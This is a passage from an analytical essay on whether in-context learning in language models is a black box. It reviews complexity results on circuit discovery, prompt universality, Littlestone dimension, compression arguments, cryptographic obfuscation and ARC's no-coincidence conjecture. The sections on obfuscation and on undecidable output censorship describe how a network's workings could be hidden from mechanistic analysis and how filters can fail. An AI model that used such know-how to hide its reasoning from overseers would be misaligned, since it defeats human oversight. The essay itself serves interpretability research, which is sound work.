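Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find a circuit. A circuit is "sufficient" if it still gives the network's output when everything else is removed. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even for a single input. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Such a method would also solve many well-known problems in scheduling, routing and logic in polynomial time.

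A small invented network illustrates the difficulty. Its first layer has three neurons, which are always active. Its second layer has six, each active if it receives a signal from at least one neuron in the first layer. The output is 1 only if all six are active.

| First-layer neuron | Second-layer neurons it activates |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |

A researcher who starts with the most influential neuron picks A, and then needs both B and C to activate neurons 5 and 6, even though B and C are enough without A. She can check every combination when there are only three neurons, but with hundreds she faces the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard and has no known shortcut that works on every network.

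Adolfi and colleagues proved that many related search problems are also hard for MLPs, including finding which parts to ablate or patch. Restricting features such as the MLP's depth often doesn't help, and neither does settling for an approximate answer. The difficulty presumably carries over to transformers, which contain MLPs.

Concluding from these proofs that in-context learning is a black box requires two uncertain assumptions: that the hard cases include trained language models, and that an explanation needs the smallest circuit.

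NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works on every network, including those built to be difficult. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Training might likewise produce networks that are much easier to search than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues raise this possibility, and nobody has proved or disproved it. Hu and colleagues found three heads that carry most of the constant in Llama-3. This is encouraging for addition, but it doesn't show that three is the minimum or that the same search would work for other tasks.

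The second assumption fails because less demanding searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail. Suppose a researcher removes Llama-3's heads in a fixed order. The whole model gives the answer and the model with no heads does not, so at some point removing one more head makes it fail. She can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes ten tests for 1,024 heads.

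The resulting circuit may still include hundreds of idle heads. She can improve it by trying to remove the remaining heads one at a time, starting over after each successful removal, until removing any head would change the answer. This takes at most about 525,000 tests, which is a lot but feasible. The final circuit might not be the smallest one, and removing heads in a different order might produce a different circuit. But the model isn't a black box just because the explanation includes 40 heads when 35 would be enough.

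*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by contrast, presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results therefore support the view that a short description can exist yet be infeasible to find, but only for some networks, and mainly when the description must be the shortest possible.

### Prompts as programs

Some questions have no general solution, no matter how much computing power is available. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute anything that any computer can, given the right prompt.

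They first designed a small programming language. A program works on two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and uses seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, jump if it is 1, and halt. Then they specified a transformer that runs such programs. The prompt contains the program, and the transformer writes down every step in a chain of thought. It looks back over these steps to work out what is on the tapes and which instruction comes next. The system needs only 23 different tokens.

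For example, this program takes seven tokens as a prompt:

1. Move right one cell.
2. If this cell holds 0, go back to instruction 1.
3. Halt.

The transformer reaches a 1 and stops if there is one to the right, but repeats the same four tokens forever if the tape is blank.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs 9, unless all programs have the property or none do. Because every program corresponds to a prompt for Qiu's transformer, no procedure can decide, for every prompt, whether the transformer will ever output 9. Someone could conclude from this that in-context learning is a black box in principle.

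This conclusion has three problems. The first is that the transformer in the theorem is idealized. Its arithmetic is exact, or at least gains precision as the text gets longer, and it can write without limit. A real model has fixed precision and a limited context, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, and a procedure could in principle run the model on all of them. In practice this is infeasible, because with 23 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 there are about 10¹³⁶² prompts of full length.

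A model can answer "3→5, 10→12, 7→" without a chain of thought. Llama-3 produces the 9 in one pass through its 32 layers, and one pass always ends. Qiu and colleagues point out that, without a chain of thought, transformers of fixed size are far from universal and can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. So Rice's theorem has no bearing on most experiments in this field, which study a single answer after a list of examples.

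The most serious problem is that a system can be explained completely even if its behaviour is undecidable. Engineers understand how a laptop's processor works, although no procedure can predict everything that programs on the laptop will do. Qiu's transformer is an even better example, because its designers can state what its parts do.

One of its operations has to find an earlier step at which the running total of some values, such as moves left and right, was the same as it is now. Attention computes averages, not totals. Suppose the total is 2 after five steps and 2 again after eight. The averages are 0.4 and 0.25, which don't match. So the transformer stores each average together with 1 divided by the number of steps, which gives the pairs

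$$(0.4,\ 0.2) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.25,\ 0.125)$$

The first number is twice the second in both pairs, so the two vectors point in the same direction. Layer normalization rescales each vector to length 1, which makes them identical, and an attention head can then match them.

Every part of the transformer has an explanation at this level of detail. Its learning procedure, if we can call it that, is to read a program and run it. The proof of the theorem contains this description, which is short, complete, and true even for programs whose behaviour nobody can predict. The theorem therefore does not support the view that the procedure has no short description.

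### Prompts that approximate any function

Other universality results concern continuous functions instead of programs. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) studies prefixes, which are vectors placed before the input. According to the summary of this line of work in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the transformer needs depth proportional to the sequence's length.

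A simple example makes this plausible. Each vector in the prefix could stand for one point and store the function's value there. A head that attends mostly to the vectors closest to the new input then returns a weighted average of the nearby values, which becomes more accurate with more vectors. To make such a head add 2, the prefix could store 3 at the point for 1, 4 at the point for 2 and so on, and the head would return 9 when given 7. The function could be read directly from the values stored in the prefix.

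A typed prompt allows less freedom than a prefix, because its tokens must come from the model's vocabulary, while a prefix can contain any vectors. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* lists prompting for discrete functions as still unexplored in this framework.

By August 2026, *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* had extended the claims to untrained networks. Like Dherin and colleagues' rewriting of a prompt as a change to the weights, this property holds for random networks, so it can't explain how a trained model learns from examples or show that the trained model is inexplicable. These results establish that a description of the weights alone doesn't determine what the model does, because that also depends on the prompt. An explanation of in-context learning has to describe that dependence anyway.

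### Mistakes that nobody can count in advance

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, treat in-context learning as a game of prediction. The model has learned a set of safe responses to a forbidden request. As it writes, it predicts whether each candidate token belongs to the safest response, and each wrong prediction counts as a mistake. They ask whether anyone can calculate in advance how many mistakes to expect.

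The relevant measure is Littlestone's dimension, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone. It is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner makes in the worst case. Take two invented sets of eight responses:

- In the first set, each response contains exactly one of eight tokens. A learner who always answers "no" makes one mistake, on the token that does belong, and then knows the response. The dimension is 1.
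- In the second set, the responses are all the possible combinations of three tokens, including none of them. Knowing about one token says nothing about the others, so the worst case is a mistake on each. The dimension is 3.

Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, for large sets, no polynomial-time method can approximate the dimension to within a constant factor, assuming a randomized version of the exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, this hypothesis is that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, even for methods that use randomness. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that a model's alignment can be unpredictable. They think this has an advantage, because attackers face the same difficulty when trying to make the model fail in a particular way.

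The mathematics doesn't carry over easily to a real model. The dimension describes the best possible learner, and the argument analyses an algorithm that calculates dimensions at every step, which a language model is unlikely to do. For an actual model, the dimension is only a lower limit on the worst case. A developer can still estimate how often the model fails by running it on 10,000 forbidden requests.

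An upper limit on the dimension is also easy to calculate. Forcing *d* mistakes requires at least 2ᵈ different responses, because every mistake has to leave both answers open. A set of a million responses therefore has a dimension of at most 19. The true value is hard to find and may be far lower. In the earlier set of eight responses, the limit was 3 but the dimension was 1.

Mistakes that are hard to predict may not be hard to explain. The best possible learner, for example, has a short description. It keeps a list of all the responses that still fit. For each new token, it divides the list into responses that contain the token and responses that don't, predicts the answer given by the group with the higher dimension, and removes the responses that turn out to be wrong. This algorithm is easy to follow, but its maximum number of mistakes is hard to calculate.

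A simpler example is the procedure that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 7, this takes 16 steps and climbs as high as 52. We understand the procedure completely, but nobody has proved that it stops for every positive whole number. Conversely, Bigelow and colleagues' short formula predicts how likely Llama-3.1 is to answer in character, although nobody knows how the network produces those answers.

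An adequate explanation of in-context learning should still predict particular cases, such as the model's answer to "3→5, 10→18, 7→". Someone who knows the algorithm can make these predictions by working through its steps. Bounding the errors over every possible sequence is a much stronger requirement. Gross and colleagues similarly understood the main algorithm in their small networks but could not always turn that understanding into a good guarantee.

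Undecidability results for language models have the same limitation. Glukhov and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can reliably censor a model's outputs. Spelda and Stritecky call this result important but difficult to apply to real models. It matters a great deal to someone who wants a perfect filter, but it doesn't support any of the fundamental readings of "black box", because they all concern descriptions of the mechanism.

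### Too large to summarize

The case against short explanations is usually less formal. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a model as complex as today's largest ones probably has no account that is both faithful and short enough to grasp. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. An advanced model's abilities are in its weights, which fill terabytes.
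2. People can work only with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably have done the same work.
4. A summary that covers only the main patterns leaves out the rare cases, and those are often where the risks are.

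Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognizing pedestrians in pictures, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. They recommend studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

The total size of a network's weights sets only an upper limit on how long an explanation of it has to be. Gibson and colleagues' networks had about 91,000 weights, but those that counted pairs of symbols followed a rule that fits on one line.

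*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, gives a more extreme example. DeepMind's game-playing network AlphaZero learned without outside training data, so in principle the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce every weight. Together they are a very short description of a large network, but using it means repeating the whole training run, and it doesn't explain why AlphaZero prefers a certain move. The essay suggests supplementing it with a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run. A useful explanation has to be both short and quick to apply, and these requirements can conflict.

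Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that no description of a language model can be as short as one of AlphaZero, because a language model's knowledge comes from its training text. No paragraph contains everything Llama-3 has learned about prices, football and French verbs. But an explanation of how it learns from a prompt doesn't have to include all of that, just as an explanation of how people learn languages doesn't have to include a dictionary of each one.

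Distinguishing the learning procedure from the learned rule helps show where the disagreement lies. Some learned rules are short, such as "add 2" in Llama-3. Others are long, such as the rules of Kalamang that a model learns from a grammar book, though people can read much of that material in the prompt. The length of a learned rule is not evidence of how long the learning procedure is.

The procedure itself may still consist of countless small preferences about which patterns to expect. The argument about rare cases is strongest for such a procedure. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts did less well, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. An account of addition from examples could fail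 in the same way if the numbers were football scores, and a list of all such exceptions might be very long.

A long list of exceptions would not make the main procedure unintelligible, though. People use grammars hundreds of pages long without holding them in mind all at once, so the limit of one paragraph is too strict. The compression argument is good evidence that no short description of a model's entire behaviour exists. But "add 2" does have a short description, and whether the learning procedure has one depends on how much of it is general, which we can't infer from the size of the file.

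### Programs made unreadable on purpose

Cryptographers have tried to hide how a program works from people who can read all of its code. Their main standard is indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator meets it if, for any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no feasible analysis of the obfuscated code can determine which program it came from.

A program can learn to double a number from examples either by calculating a coefficient or by comparing the new input with the stored ones. If someone wrote these methods as two equally long programs and obfuscated one of them, a researcher could still discover by experiment that the obfuscated program doubles its input. But she could never tell from its code which of the two methods it came from, even though she could read every instruction.

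According to the Alignment Research Center's essay, most cryptographers believe that this kind of obfuscation is possible. A large enough neural network can contain any such program, so if they are right, some networks have a simple origin that nobody could recover from the weights. Such a network would be a black box even though all its weights are visible. It is the clearest case of a short description that exists but that no feasible search would find. The center accepts that, in the worst case, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless against weights that an adversary had obfuscated.

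It is much less clear that training produces anything like this. An obfuscator deliberately scrambles a program with secret random values so that no trace of the original remains. Training changes weights to improve predictions, and hiding how those predictions are made wouldn't make them more accurate. Researchers have also found readable parts in trained models, which should not happen if training obfuscated everything. But code can become unreadable without anyone intending it, and some readable parts don't guarantee that the rest is readable.

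### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center wants to know whether surprising behaviour in a network always has an explanation in its structure. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, for example, mathematicians would look for a reason and expect to find one. A trained language model is similarly surprising, because it predicts text far better than a network with random weights.

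The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates where each gate's output determines its input. Each circuit *C* in the conjecture takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. It has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

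For a random circuit this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, the chance that none of them does is about

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

With *n* = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and we would expect about 1,024 of them to give an output ending in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

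The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm *V*, which runs in polynomial time and receives the circuit together with a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property *P*, some advice string of polynomial length makes *V* accept the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes *V* accept.

The advice string serves as the explanation by identifying whatever structure gives the circuit its unlikely property. The second condition prevents *V* from accepting everything.

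The 99% figure matters because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the Alignment Research Center and most complexity theorists think is false. At 99%, *V* may also accept some circuits that lack property *P*, provided they are unusual. For example, a circuit might leave its first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the rest. Its chance of having *P* is then about 37%, so having it would not be a great coincidence, and *V* can accept the circuit on that basis without determining whether it has *P*.

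The evidence so far is thin. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the conjecture's supporters report that the small circuits they generated with property *P* all had very obvious structure, but they don't know whether this holds for large ones. They also say that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. One critic there, following the physicist Stephen Wolfram, argues that many mathematical facts are simply true and that checking them is the shortest way to establish them. The reply is that the principle covers only coincidences far too unlikely to occur by chance, so there need not be a reason why some arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* adds that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which gives a sceptic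 more ways to refute it.

Even if the conjecture is true and carries over from logic gates to language models, we would learn less from it about black boxes than one might hope, because the advice string only has to be of polynomial length and so can be longer than the circuit it explains. The Alignment Research Center suspects that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is enough, but for Llama-3 that could still mean billions of symbols. A commenter asked whether a giant compressed lookup table would count as an explanation of a model's performance, and was told that the explanation would indeed have to include facts like "Obama" usually following "Barack".

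The researchers don't require people to be able to understand the explanation either. They want to use it in other algorithms, for example to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically. So the conjecture could be true even if no short description exists or no person could follow the description.

It could also be true even if nobody can find the explanation. Suppose someone obfuscates a simple circuit with property *P* into another circuit that also has *P*. An advice string for the new circuit can consist of the original circuit, its explanation and the random values used in the obfuscation. The checker repeats the obfuscation, confirms that it gets the same circuit, and accepts. The explanation is easy to check, but someone who has only the obfuscated circuit can't feasibly recover it.

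If the conjecture is false, there are circuits whose unlikely behaviour has no explanation that any fast algorithm could check. Showing that training produces such circuits would require a further argument. The Alignment Research Center says that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and to change its research direction.

To deal with the danger of obfuscation, the Alignment Research Center currently plans to record each new structure as it forms during training, rather than analyse only the finished weights. This would be like keeping the original circuit and the random values, without which the explanation is lost. In its essay, the center admits that the plan is at an early stage and that its researchers do not yet fully understand how to identify and use such structure in even one non-trivial case. The plan also requires access to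 the training run. Outsiders can partly follow the training of the Pythia models because the developers published intermediate weights, which Yin and Steinhardt used to see function-vector heads develop. They can't do the same for Llama-3, because Meta released only finished versions.
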